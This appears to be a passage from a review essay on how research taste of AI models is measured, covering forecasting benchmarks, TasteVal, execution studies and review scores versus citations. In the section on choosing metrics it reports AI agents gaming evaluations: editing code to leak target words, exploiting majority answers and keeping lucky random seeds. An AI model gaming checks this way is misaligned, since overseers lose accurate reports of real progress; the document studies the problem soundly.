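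Someone choosing experiments from the models' forecasts should expect smaller effects than the models predict. Fitting outcomes against predictions for Opus 5.5 gives a slope of 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80 (its R² divided by its slope of predictions against outcomes), so each extra point of predicted gain brought only about 0.8 points of actual gain. For Kimi K3 the figure was about 0.6. Bansal and colleagues conclude instead that all five models underestimate large changes, because Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations when the actual gain was two. This seems to be the wrong way to read the numbers, because a forecaster with incomplete information should make predictions that vary less than the outcomes. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the slope of predictions against outcomes equals R², and Opus 5.5's slope of 0.61 was higher than its R² of 0.49.

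This study also shows how many failures a full record contains. When asked for improvements, Fable 5.1 produced them 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. Each change was run only once, so it is unclear how much of the unexplained variation was noise.

A higher score doesn't always mean a better idea. Entrants in one competition had to predict whether someone asking strangers for a free pizza would get one. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column with the giver's username, if known. This raised the score by 2.75 standard deviations, close to the 2.96 that Opus 5.5 predicted. But a known giver largely reveals that the person got the pizza, so the idea was worthless for predicting new requests.

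### Predictions in the natural sciences

Models do worse at predicting laboratory results. *SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), contains 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Specialists described each experiment without its result and wrote a multiple-choice, numerical or open question about what happened. Without web search, fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered 14% to 26% of the questions correctly. Human experts in the relevant subfields were right about 20% of the time.

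These percentages can't be compared with those for pairs, because a numerical answer had to fall within an accepted range, which a guess would almost never do. The models are about a year old, so newer ones may do better. Background knowledge chosen by specialists improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, while background the models wrote themselves usually reduced it.

People and models differed most clearly in knowing which results they could predict. Experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated impossible to answer without the experiment and about 80% of the time on those they rated very feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever feasibility rating they gave. They did better on questions the experts considered predictable, so their own ratings missed a real difference between the questions.

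The ability to tell which results are uncertain may be closer to research taste than predictive accuracy is. An experiment is less informative if its result is easy to predict, so a reviewer without this ability will struggle to say which experiments are worth running.

### Choices in the middle of a task

Researchers also have to decide what to do next during a project. *The Tasteful Agent* by Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduces Taste-Bench, a set of 502 such decisions from recorded work by AI agents. The model being tested reads the task and the work so far, then chooses between two next steps without seeing what followed.

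The labels come from recorded test results and task scores, not from anyone's opinion of the better step. The researchers used two kinds of decision:

- In 172 questions, two attempts at the same task took different directions, and the direction from the more successful attempt is the right answer.
- In the other 330, an agent tried one direction, ran into a failure and switched to another that worked. The direction that worked is the right answer.

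In one question, an agent has to repair a language model whose table of word representations is damaged. It can retrain the table or rescale it. In the recorded attempts, retraining cut the error measure to 7.4, while rescaling left it at 10.1.

Language models still played a large part in building the test. GPT-5.6 Sol found the decisions and wrote the options. Four other models then removed questions that all four could answer from the wording alone, and kept only those where all four agreed with the label after seeing the full record. In a human review of 100 questions, 170 of 172 clear judgements agreed with the label. The reviewers had already seen the outcomes, so their agreement supports the labels but doesn't show that anyone could have chosen correctly beforehand.

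GPT-5.6 Sol also had the highest score, 59.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 59.5%. Pan and colleagues compare this with the 25% expected from guessing separately in each order. But Sol changed its answer when the order changed on only 54 of the 502 questions, so 50% is a more suitable comparison. Only 112 of the questions come from machine-learning research, and the rest are about software engineering. Claude Opus 5 did best on the research questions, with 64.3%.

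Average accuracy across 14 models was 62.3% when the work so far contained decisive evidence, but only 21.0% when the better direction became clear only after further work. More reasoning didn't help the two models tested at different settings. The way the researchers selected the questions may partly explain why the 21.0% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. In the 330 questions with a failed first attempt, an agent had already chosen the wrong direction, and similar models may find the same direction attractive. The researchers also removed questions that all four models could answer from the wording, which excluded many in which the better option looks better. The test therefore contains an unusually high share of questions with a tempting wrong answer, and its scores don't measure how often models choose badly in ordinary work.

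Training on these decisions may still be useful. Pan and colleagues trained a smaller model on the software questions, which raised its accuracy on unseen tasks from 30.0% to 47.9%. When they gave its advice to an agent working on 41 software tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. Advice that was always right raised it to 39.0%. The decisions came from earlier attempts at the same tasks, so even poor advice would have shown the agent where difficult choices arose in those attempts. Giving the agent randomly chosen advice about the same decisions would show how much of the improvement came from better judgement.

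## Running the ideas to see what they yield

A record of past experiments covers only ideas that someone chose to run, so someone has to carry out a new proposal to find out whether it works. This gives more direct evidence than any opinion of the proposal, but *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that it is expensive and that the result depends on the implementer's skill as well as the quality of the idea.

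### Ideas carried out by researchers

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, took their ideas from the blind comparison that Kanke recounts, in which a language model's ideas had seemed more novel than people's. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024. All the ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, for instance to reduce bias or write better code. Each researcher chose familiar topics and received a random idea from them, without being told whether a person or the model had written it. Forty-three researchers finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas.

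They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the method. They spent 103 hours on average and were paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, so each idea cost about $2,660, not counting computing costs. Then 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas had come from, scored the papers and the code, with four or five reviews for each project.

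| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The human ideas ended up ahead, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their advantage, not that they were worse. Neither group scored well. On the reviewers' scales, a 5 for effectiveness means mixed results, and a 4 overall means rejection at a major conference.

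The effectiveness scores are the closest the study comes to comparing forecasts with outcomes. Before execution, reviewers scored how well they expected each method to work, and afterwards different reviewers scored how well it had worked. For the 19 human ideas, the average forecast (4.83) nearly matched the average result (4.78). But the correlation between forecast and result across those ideas was only 0.02, so the reviewers showed no sign of knowing which ones would work.

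The overall scores show a similar pattern. Their correlation before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. The combined correlation is about 0.02, with a plausible range of −0.30 to 0.33. Noise in both sets of scores would weaken these correlations, so the reviewers may have had some foresight that the study was too small to detect.

Si and colleagues also compared the reasons reviewers gave. Before the experiments were run, many reviewers assumed they would succeed. Afterwards, nearly all discussed the measured results, and many more complained about missing baselines, poorly chosen metrics, high computing costs or methods that wouldn't generalise.

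Some of the AI ideas also called for work that was impractical or impossible. One reviewer had liked a plan to have native speakers rate a model's answers, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model instead to save time and money. A later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Six AI ideas and no human ideas had a human study replaced in this way, although excluding those six didn't change the conclusions. Another AI idea called for a dataset that does not exist.

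These scores are still opinions, even if reviewers based them on results. Running an experiment doesn't make an idea less original, yet the AI ideas lost a full point for novelty. The new reviewers may have known of more similar work, or disappointing results may have made the ideas seem less original. Reviewers were also now reading a researcher's paper rather than a proposal.

The comparison has a few other weaknesses. Of the 66 researchers who started, 23 did not finish. One had an idea too vague to carry out, and Si and colleagues say the others left for personal reasons, but people may give up more easily on a bad idea. Those who finished spent about 19 fewer hours on AI ideas than on human ones. This probably doesn't explain much, because reviewers rated the two groups' code equally good and their papers equally faithful to the original ideas. Reviewers did rate the AI projects as less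 sound, which could reflect either the original plans or the researchers' work.

### Ideas carried out by a program

Paying people to run ideas limits a study to a few dozen ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a program that can run hundreds.

1. A language model reads an idea in plain English and the code of an existing method. It drafts ten versions of the necessary changes and revises any that do not fit the code.
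2. A scheduler takes the first version that fits and finds a free machine.
3. The machine runs the experiment and returns a score.

They used it in two environments. In the first, the goal was to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed error on web text as quickly as possible. In the second, the goal was to make a small model more accurate on math problems by changing GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that rewards answers that are better than the model's other attempts at the same question.

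The scores then guided an evolutionary search. In each round, the language model received earlier ideas with their results. It wrote variants of those that had beaten the starting method, along with some completely new ideas. The share of variants grew from round to round. The table shows the best results after ten rounds or fewer.

| | Mathematics accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Starting method | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
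| Evolutionary search | 69.4% | 19.7 minutes |
| Best human result | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human results are 68.8%, the best student score in a Stanford course that set the same task as an assignment, and 2.1 minutes, the record in a public speed contest. The search beat the student but fell far short of the record. It did use its feedback well, since over three rounds with GPT-5 it found better ideas than the same model did when it wrote the same number of ideas without seeing any results.

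The narrow win over the student probably means little. Each search in the mathematics environment covered 500 ideas, apparently with one run per idea, and each idea's score was the highest accuracy it reached at any point in training. If all 500 ideas were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best would look about three points better than it was. That is five times the lead over the student, but far too little to explain the 21-point gain over the starting method.

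Si, Yang and colleagues also used the scores as rewards to train a smaller model to propose ideas, with less success. In the mathematics environment, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best idea in each round didn't improve. In the other environment, 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round made one of two simple changes, either swapping one standard normalisation step for another or averaging the model's weights over the course of training. By the last round, 119 ideas did.

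The reward favored changes that were easy to implement correctly, because an idea earned nothing if the program failed to implement it. The final average of 0.343 was still well below the 0.480 that the unchanged method would have earned, so much of the improvement may have come from fewer failures rather than better ideas. Training on execution outcomes can teach a model to propose safe ideas, much as training on citations may teach it to follow fashion. This is a problem for research, where one excellent idea is often worth more than a hundred that slightly improve the average.

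Agents can also crowd together without any such training. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on a problem in AI alignment: how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. They measured the share of the performance gap that a method closed:

(S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak model's accuracy, C is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels, and S is its accuracy when trained with the new method. If W is 60%, C is 80% and S is 75%, the method closes 75% of the gap between W and C.

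The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the researchers had reached only 0.23 in seven days. The comparison was uneven, because the researchers were tuning four published methods, while the agents could try anything and worked for 800 hours in total. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon settled on a few approaches, but they progressed faster and finished with a higher score when each was assigned a different starting direction. So at least some of the judgement about where to look still came from outside the agents.

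### How TasteVal separates ideas from coding

In the studies above, whoever implemented an idea could make it look better or worse. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem in TasteVal by having a separate agent, the Coder, do the coding for the model under test, the Researcher. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8. Human experts worked with the same Coder, which wasn't told whether its instructions came from a person or a model.

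The Coder must follow each description exactly and may not interpret results or suggest what to try next. A monitoring model sends a description back if the Coder would have to make research decisions to carry it out. A second monitor checks the Coder's reports for advice and for scores on the hidden test data.

The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published a task they had decided not to use. The Researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about five billion, drawn from unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A small language model trains on the selection, and its error is averaged over the languages with equal weight. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. A sensible first experiment might give each language an equal share, which would mean repeating the Zulu text more than four times. The Researcher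 then has to decide whether to remove junk pages or change the balance between languages next.

Each attempt allows 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and paid them to read up on the subject for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task served as the expert baseline, a higher bar than a typical expert would set. Each model made six attempts per task.

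### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn score a model by its compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's computing hours / model's computing hours

Two attempts rarely finish with the same score, so their hours are compared at the lower of the two final scores. The comparison uses the hours the higher-scoring attempt took to reach that lower score, and the full 40-hour budget for the other attempt.

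Suppose a model and an expert each spend 40 hours on each of two tasks. On the first, the model matches the expert's final score after 20 hours and then beats it, so the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. On the second, the model finishes with a score that the expert passed after 10 hours, so the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The overall figure is the geometric mean, √(2 × 0.25) ≈ 0.71, so the model is less efficient than the expert. An ordinary average would give 1.125 and wrongly put the model ahead.

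Counting the whole budget can exaggerate differences. If the expert in the first task had reached the final score after 15 hours and then stopped improving, the multiplier would still be 2, even though the expert reached it sooner than the model. The method also can't measure how far a model exceeds the expert's best score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result into expert units.

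| | Compute multiplier | Plausible range (95%) | Final score (expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Expert baseline | 1.00 | | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.21 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.22 |

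Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose whole range lies above 1. The ranges are wide because there are few tasks and a model's multiplier can vary greatly between them. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the tasks, so their figures cover seven.

Opus 5.5's final scores were only 14% higher than the experts', measured from a deliberately weak starting solution, so its compute multiplier of 2.3 doesn't mean that its ideas were 2.3 times as good. Progress usually slows as an attempt goes on, so a small improvement near the end can be worth many hours of computing. The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while their final scores have doubled about every 15 months since 2023.

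### What the models did well and badly

The experts were better than the models at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The experts also tended to change one thing at a time and proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, compared with 24 for Opus 5.5. The best models still beat the experts, possibly because Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with little noise in the scoring. The experts' habits might help more on noisier problems.

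None of the models invented a method. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions by how far they departed from published work. Most of the weaker submissions only tuned a standard recipe, while the stronger ones usually combined published components. A few changed a component's structure, but none contained a new component. A check of about 1,600 more experiments from the best attempts also found no new components.

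The experts didn't invent anything either, so this is less damning than it sounds. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned recipes, 72% were new combinations and 8% had a modified component. With 40 hours of computing, combining known methods may be the best strategy. TasteVal therefore can't show whether a model would recognise a truly new idea as worth pursuing.

More thinking seemed to help. Jaffe and Sherburn ran a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep working between experiments instead of waiting for results. This version often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for abandoning an experiment, and it searched the literature more widely. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, although the range (0.86 to 2.18) includes no improvement.

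They also tested forecasting on 1,173 experiments from the main attempts. Each model received the description of an experiment and the earlier results from the same attempt, then predicted the score. The researchers divided each error by the typical change between one score and the next. Predicting that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.61. The researchers repeated 24 experiments nine times each and estimated from the results that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures. Better forecasts should improve the compute multiplier, since a Researcher that can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to use computing time on it.

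An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. Computing time was about $100 of each figure, and most of the experts' cost was salary, at $119 an hour. The 24 expert attempts would have cost about $219,000. That is a lot for eight tasks, but later models can be compared with the same attempts without paying experts again.

### The skill of whoever runs the idea

*The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), a study of economics research, warns that a brilliant idea can lose to a mediocre one that is executed much better. In the execution study by Si and colleagues, only one researcher carried out each idea. Random assignment should even out differences in researchers' skill between the human and AI groups, but not between individual ideas. This may be one reason the scores before and after execution hardly correlated.

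Automated execution has the same problem. In the mathematics environment of Si, Yang and colleagues, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when the same model implemented them, but only 42% did when GPT-5 implemented them. Early in the reinforcement learning experiment, ideas that followed longer reasoning also failed more often, probably because they were more complicated. If failed runs are counted as bad ideas, the labels will be biased against ambitious ideas, and an AI reviewer that recognises their promise will score lower.

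Using the same Coder for every model makes TasteVal fairer, but that Coder may implement familiar methods better than unusual ones. Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether separating directing from coding held models back. Opus 4.8 had a compute multiplier of 0.84 when it directed the Coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself, so the separation made no clear difference for that model.

How someone describes an idea matters too. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) tests whether research ideas are specific enough to implement, and its experiments suggest that filling a gap in the description can make the implementation more faithful. In TasteVal, the monitor rejected an average of 5.6 descriptions per attempt from the experts, mostly for leaving out details, and 0.5 from Opus 5.5. Rejections used no computing time, and the experts had far fewer by the end. But a human colleague would probably have asked a question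 or filled in the gap.

### Choosing what to measure

Running an idea is only as good a test as the metric used to score it. While Si, Yang and colleagues were developing their pretraining environment, models several times changed the code so that the trained model could see the words it was supposed to predict, which greatly improves the score but is useless.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues had similar trouble even though they had tried to remove shortcuts from their data. On mathematics problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let it score well without learning anything about training on weak labels. Agents also tried different random seeds and kept the ones that scored well by chance. Limiting how often agents could submit answers helped only if the limit was extremely strict. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research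 is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

In ordinary research, people often have to work out how to measure progress. Jaffe and Sherburn imitated this in four of their tasks by hiding the scoring rule and the validation data. Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. Both models lost more than half of their efficiency, which suggests that much of it depends on having a clear metric. But with only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had worked with the scoring rule.

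The models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled its prediction of the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of the training data for testing, but scores on that data often predicted the real score badly. Choosing a good measure is arguably part of research taste, but most execution studies don't test it because they supply the measure in advance.

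Some subjects have no agreed measure. Anthropic has described measuring the success of alignment research as enormously challenging, though it has since had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of failures such as deception and flattery. Expert preference, the target that Baig and colleagues chose, is one substitute for an agreed measure.

### Small and fast experiments

Researchers can run many ideas only if each test takes little time and computing power, so they tend to use small models and short experiments. An idea that works under those conditions may fail elsewhere. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried two of their agents' ideas on new kinds of data. The best one, which the agents found using data on which chatbot answers people prefer, also worked for checking mathematics and code. The other worked for mathematics but not for code.

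They also took a method that had closed 0.78 of the gap in the small experiments and tried it on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by only half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not adapted the method well enough, and they made only one attempt. Still, an AI reviewer that had picked this idea would be right according to the small experiments but apparently wrong according to the large one.

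Fast feedback changes the kind of judgement a test requires. TasteVal's tasks typically take less than ten minutes to score, and a model can run a couple of dozen experiments in one attempt, so it can learn from a few poor early choices and recover. A laboratory that can afford only one large training run a year has to choose well before it sees any results. For a similar reason, Jaffe and Sherburn accept that their tasks may overstate how well models would do in leading AI laboratories.

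TasteVal handles chance better than most of these studies. Models make six attempts at each task, and the final score comes from test data that the Researcher never sees. A large automated search usually can't repeat every idea, but it could rerun the top few with new random seeds and report only the new scores, so that the luck that put an idea first doesn't inflate its reported score.

### A problem fixed in advance

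All of these studies set the problem, or at least the topic, before the model began. This is hard to avoid, because results on different problems have no common scale. An experiment can show that one idea cuts a small model's training time by three minutes and that another raises its accuracy in mathematics by five points, but not which improvement is more valuable. Researchers can therefore use executed results to rank solutions to one problem much more easily than to rank the problems themselves.

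The same limit applies in mathematics, where a computer-checked proof takes the place of an experiment. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. This establishes correctness more firmly than an experiment can, as long as the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. But the checker gives the same result for a valid proof that some fifty-digit number isn't prime as for one that opens up a new field. Deciding whether a theorem is interesting, and whether it was worth months of someone's time, still takes judgement.

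## Where the targets agree and where they conflict

The more the targets agree, the less it matters which one testers choose. Sometimes they do agree, as when the judge that Tong and colleagues trained on citations also predicted ICLR review scores. But in the execution study by Si and colleagues, reviewers' scores for an idea hardly correlated with the scores it got after someone had carried it out. Other researchers have compared two or more targets on the same papers.

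### Review scores and citations

Cortes and Lawrence compared NeurIPS 2014 review scores with citations counted seven years after the conference. They used the logarithm of one plus the citation count so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, made a similar comparison for many more papers, using the logarithm of citations per month and leaving out papers with no citations.

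The last column shows how often the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen papers would also have more citations, assuming normal distributions.

| Papers | Number | Correlation | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, accepted | 414 | 0.05 | 52% |
| NeurIPS 2021–2023, accepted | 7,801 | 0.09 to 0.10 | 53% |
| ICLR 2018–2023, accepted | 4,920 | 0.15 | 55% |
| NeurIPS 2014, rejected but traced | 680 | 0.22 | 57% |

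The 2014 figure for accepted papers has a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, so it could be zero. The later conferences suggest that the correlation is tiny but not zero. Hoepner and colleagues also report 0.193 for all 15,002 accepted papers in their data, which is higher than the figure for any single conference year they list, possibly because it also reflects differences between venues.

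Range restriction can explain part of the weakness. As in the earlier worked example, a correlation of 0.3 across all submissions would produce roughly ICLR's 0.15, and one just under 0.2 would produce roughly the recent NeurIPS figures. But even 0.3 is not a strong correlation, since scores and citations would put only 60% of random pairs of papers in the same order.

Another selection effect may have lowered the 2014 figure further. A paper with mediocre scores is usually accepted only if an area chair sees some other merit in it, and that merit may later attract citations. The accepted papers with the lowest scores would then be cited more than their scores suggest.

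Among the papers accepted in 2014, reviewers' impact and confidence ratings correlated with citations at 0.16 and 0.25, more strongly than the overall score did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing raises both confidence and citations. The comparison slightly understates how well the overall score predicts citations, because chairs relied mainly on that score to choose papers, which narrowed its range the most.

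The 0.22 for rejected papers also has problems, partly because Cortes and Lawrence couldn't trace 584 of the 1,264 papers. Rejected papers with good scores were also more likely to get into another good venue, which may have brought them citations. Reviewers' scores didn't identify some very influential work, since the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two accepted papers.

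Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, excluding 2020. From each year, Wang took the rejected papers with the highest average scores, up to a tenth of the number accepted that year. After two years, their average citation percentile was 6.6 points higher than that of a random draw from the rejected papers. For a group one-tenth that size, the advantage was 10.7 points. So scores contain some information about later citations, even among rejected papers.

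Wang was mainly interested in the golden ticket, a rule that lets one reviewer rescue a proposal the others would reject. Its supporters argue that bold ideas get rejected when scores are averaged. To imitate the rule, Wang ranked the rejected papers by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, after adjusting for the average. The papers chosen this way had about as many citations as papers drawn at random. In 698 pairs of papers with identical average scores, having at least one score above the acceptance threshold made no clear difference to citations either.

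This result counts against the idea that a lone enthusiast has better research taste than the group. But two years of citations is a poor test of a bold idea, since novel papers tend to gather citations slowly. Wang also points out that the result concerns average citations, not the rare big success, and that 30% of the rejected papers had no verifiable citation record.

Review scores may also be getting harder to match with any other target. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) fits a model to ICLR's first-round ratings and estimates that the correlation between two reviewers' underlying opinions of a paper fell from 0.27 for the 2023 conference to 0.19 for 2027. The number of reviews per paper also fell, from about four to about three. A perfect measure of the reviewers' shared opinion would therefore correlate with the average score at about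 0.77 in 2023 but only 0.64 in 2027.

Careless reviewing doesn't seem to be the cause, at least up to 2025, because reviewers of the same paper disagreed about as much as before. But the scores of different papers moved closer together, and the share of clear-accept ratings fell from 12.0% to 7.8%. Arbuzov and colleagues can't tell whether there were fewer outstanding papers or reviewers had become more reluctant to give high scores.

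*Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) tries to measure whether a paper changed the direction of its field, which citation counts don't show. It represents each ICLR paper by two lists of numbers, one reflecting the work the paper builds on and the other reflecting the later work that builds on it. The more the two lists differ, the higher the paper's disruptiveness score. Review scores had almost no correlation with disruptiveness (at most 0.005 in either direction), and accepted papers were no more disruptive than rejected ones.

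That result depends on the measure, which uses only citations between ICLR papers. It could therefore score only 62% of the papers, and it put one award-winning paper in the bottom tenth. Reviewers may be unable to recognise disruptive work, or the measure may not capture it.

### Authors' own rankings

Authors may know better than reviewers which of their papers matter. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su, Collina and colleagues (2025) asked authors who had submitted several papers to the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) to rank them just after the deadline, before any reviews existed. The researchers then counted each paper's citations over 16 months.

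The researchers compared each author's highest-ranked and lowest-ranked papers, which keeps the author and roughly the topic the same. They repeated the comparison using review scores. The table gives average citations.

| Papers compared by | Accepted, higher | Accepted, lower | Rejected, higher | Rejected, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Final review score | 25.6 | 17.6 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
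| Score before the authors replied | 23.6 | 18.2 | 10.0 | 8.7 |

Only the differences for the authors' rankings are statistically significant, and Su and colleagues conclude that authors predict citations better than reviewers do.

Among accepted papers, this conclusion depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first but reviewers scored below the authors' other submissions. The comparison covers 280 authors. If the paper counts once in each row, leaving it out would shrink the gap for authors' rankings from 13.5 citations to about 10 and widen the gap for final scores from 7.9 to about 11, making the two gaps roughly equal. The upper quartiles, which one extreme paper barely affects, are the same for both methods, at 21 citations in the higher group and 15 in the lower.

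The evidence is better for rejected papers. The most cited of them was in the higher group under all three methods, so it can't be the reason that only the authors' rankings separated the papers clearly.

Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one of their authors, and 14 had the highest final score among an author's papers. This difference is small, and many authors had only a few papers to rank, so a paper had a fair chance of being first anyway.

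Su and colleagues rule out some simple explanations for why authors' rankings of their own papers predict citations. The top-ranked papers did not appear online noticeably earlier, and they had more citations even without self-citations. But the rankings may predict citations partly because they predict the authors' later effort, since authors also decide which papers to promote and which to revise and resubmit after a rejection. Su and colleagues checked for publicity only in the first two months after the conference began.

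ICML announced that it would use self-rankings in its 2026 decisions. That could make the rankings less informative, because authors would have a reason to give the top rank to the paper that most needs help.

### Citations and replication

Claims that replicate don't seem to attract more citations than claims that don't, and may attract fewer. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, studied 80 papers from three replication projects covering psychology, economics, and social science in *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that replicated averaged 153 fewer citations than those that failed to, or about 16 fewer a year.

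Press reports presented this difference of 153 citations as a ratio. UC San Diego's press release *A New Replication Crisis* described papers that replicate as "cited 153 times less", and the magazine Horizons wrote that those that don't were cited "over 150 times more often". A paper with 400 citations has 153 more than one with 247, but it would need nearly 38,000 to be cited 153 times as often.

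Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that journals hold interesting findings to a lower standard. Researchers betting on the replications had less confidence in the more cited papers, so experts could apparently spot some of the doubtful claims. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) offer another reason in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, arguing that scientists mainly cite papers that help them persuade readers, and that clear, significant results are the most persuasive.

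Journals could also produce the pattern without deliberately lowering their standards. Suppose interest and reliability are unrelated across all submissions and normally distributed. If a journal accepts the 10% of papers with the highest total of the two, interest and reliability will have a correlation of −0.71 among the papers it publishes. This happens because the journal rejects papers that are both dull and unreliable, so the unreliable papers it publishes are the interesting ones. If luck accounts for half the variation in the journal's scores, the correlation is still −0.26. So the finding may apply only to papers published in selective journals, and it doesn't show that interesting ideas are less reliable in general.

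The size of the gap is also uncertain. It was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, and in the psychology project alone it was small and not statistically significant. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also reports that citations don't predict replicability in psychology. The SCORE replications could support a broader test. For now, the safest conclusion is that citations help little, if at all, in identifying true claims. An AI reviewer trained on them is unlikely to learn which claims will hold up, and for papers in leading journals it might learn to prefer the weaker claims.

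The studies differ on what happens to citations after a replication fails. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found no significant change in the citation gap, and only 12% of the later citations they checked acknowledged the failure. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They compared each paper's citations after the failure with the number its earlier trend would have predicted. Average predicted citations fell 14%, from 24.1 to 20.8 a year, and the decline grew with time.

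Both findings could be right. Clark and colleagues estimate that they needed about 100 papers that failed to replicate to detect an immediate drop in citations reliably, and Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had 40. Other events, such as general criticism of a research area, could also have caused some of the decline. But even if the failed replications caused the entire 14% drop, most of the citations would remain, so waiting longer won't make citations a good test of whether a finding is true.

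### Four targets for the same AI reviews

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, compared one set of AI reviews with several targets. They had AI reviewers list problems in the first ten pages of papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. They assumed that weaker papers would attract more comments, so they counted an AI reviewer as right about a pair of papers if it wrote more comments on the one from the low-quality group, and they counted a tie as half.

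The best system, OpenAIReview running on GPT-5.5, reads a paper one passage at a time while keeping a summary of what came before. It judged 83% of pairs correctly overall, but its accuracy varied with how the researchers chose the two groups.

| Target | High group | Low group | Accuracy | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Most citations per year | Rejected and never published | 87% | 69% to 99% |
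| Conference decision | Awards, talks and spotlights | Rejected | 66% | 40% to 89% |
| Review scores | Highest average scores | Lowest average scores | 94% | 80% to 100% |
| All three combined | Award winners with the most citations and highest scores | Rejected, never published, lowest scores | 84% | 64% to 98% |

The citation target is partly an acceptance target. Nguyen and colleagues chose the high group by citations, but they chose the low group at random from rejected papers that no journal or conference had later published. A program that could recognise unpublishable papers but couldn't recognise influential ones would do well on these pairs. The 87% therefore doesn't show that comment counts predict citations. Comparing highly cited accepted papers with rarely cited accepted ones would be a better test.

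This may also be why the system did better on "citations" than on the conference decision. Some rejected papers are good ones that another venue later accepts, and the citation target excludes those from its low group. The difference could also be chance, because each group in this comparison has only ten papers. On the conference decision, the best system's range includes 50%, so it didn't clearly beat guessing, and the best versions of the three other systems didn't either.

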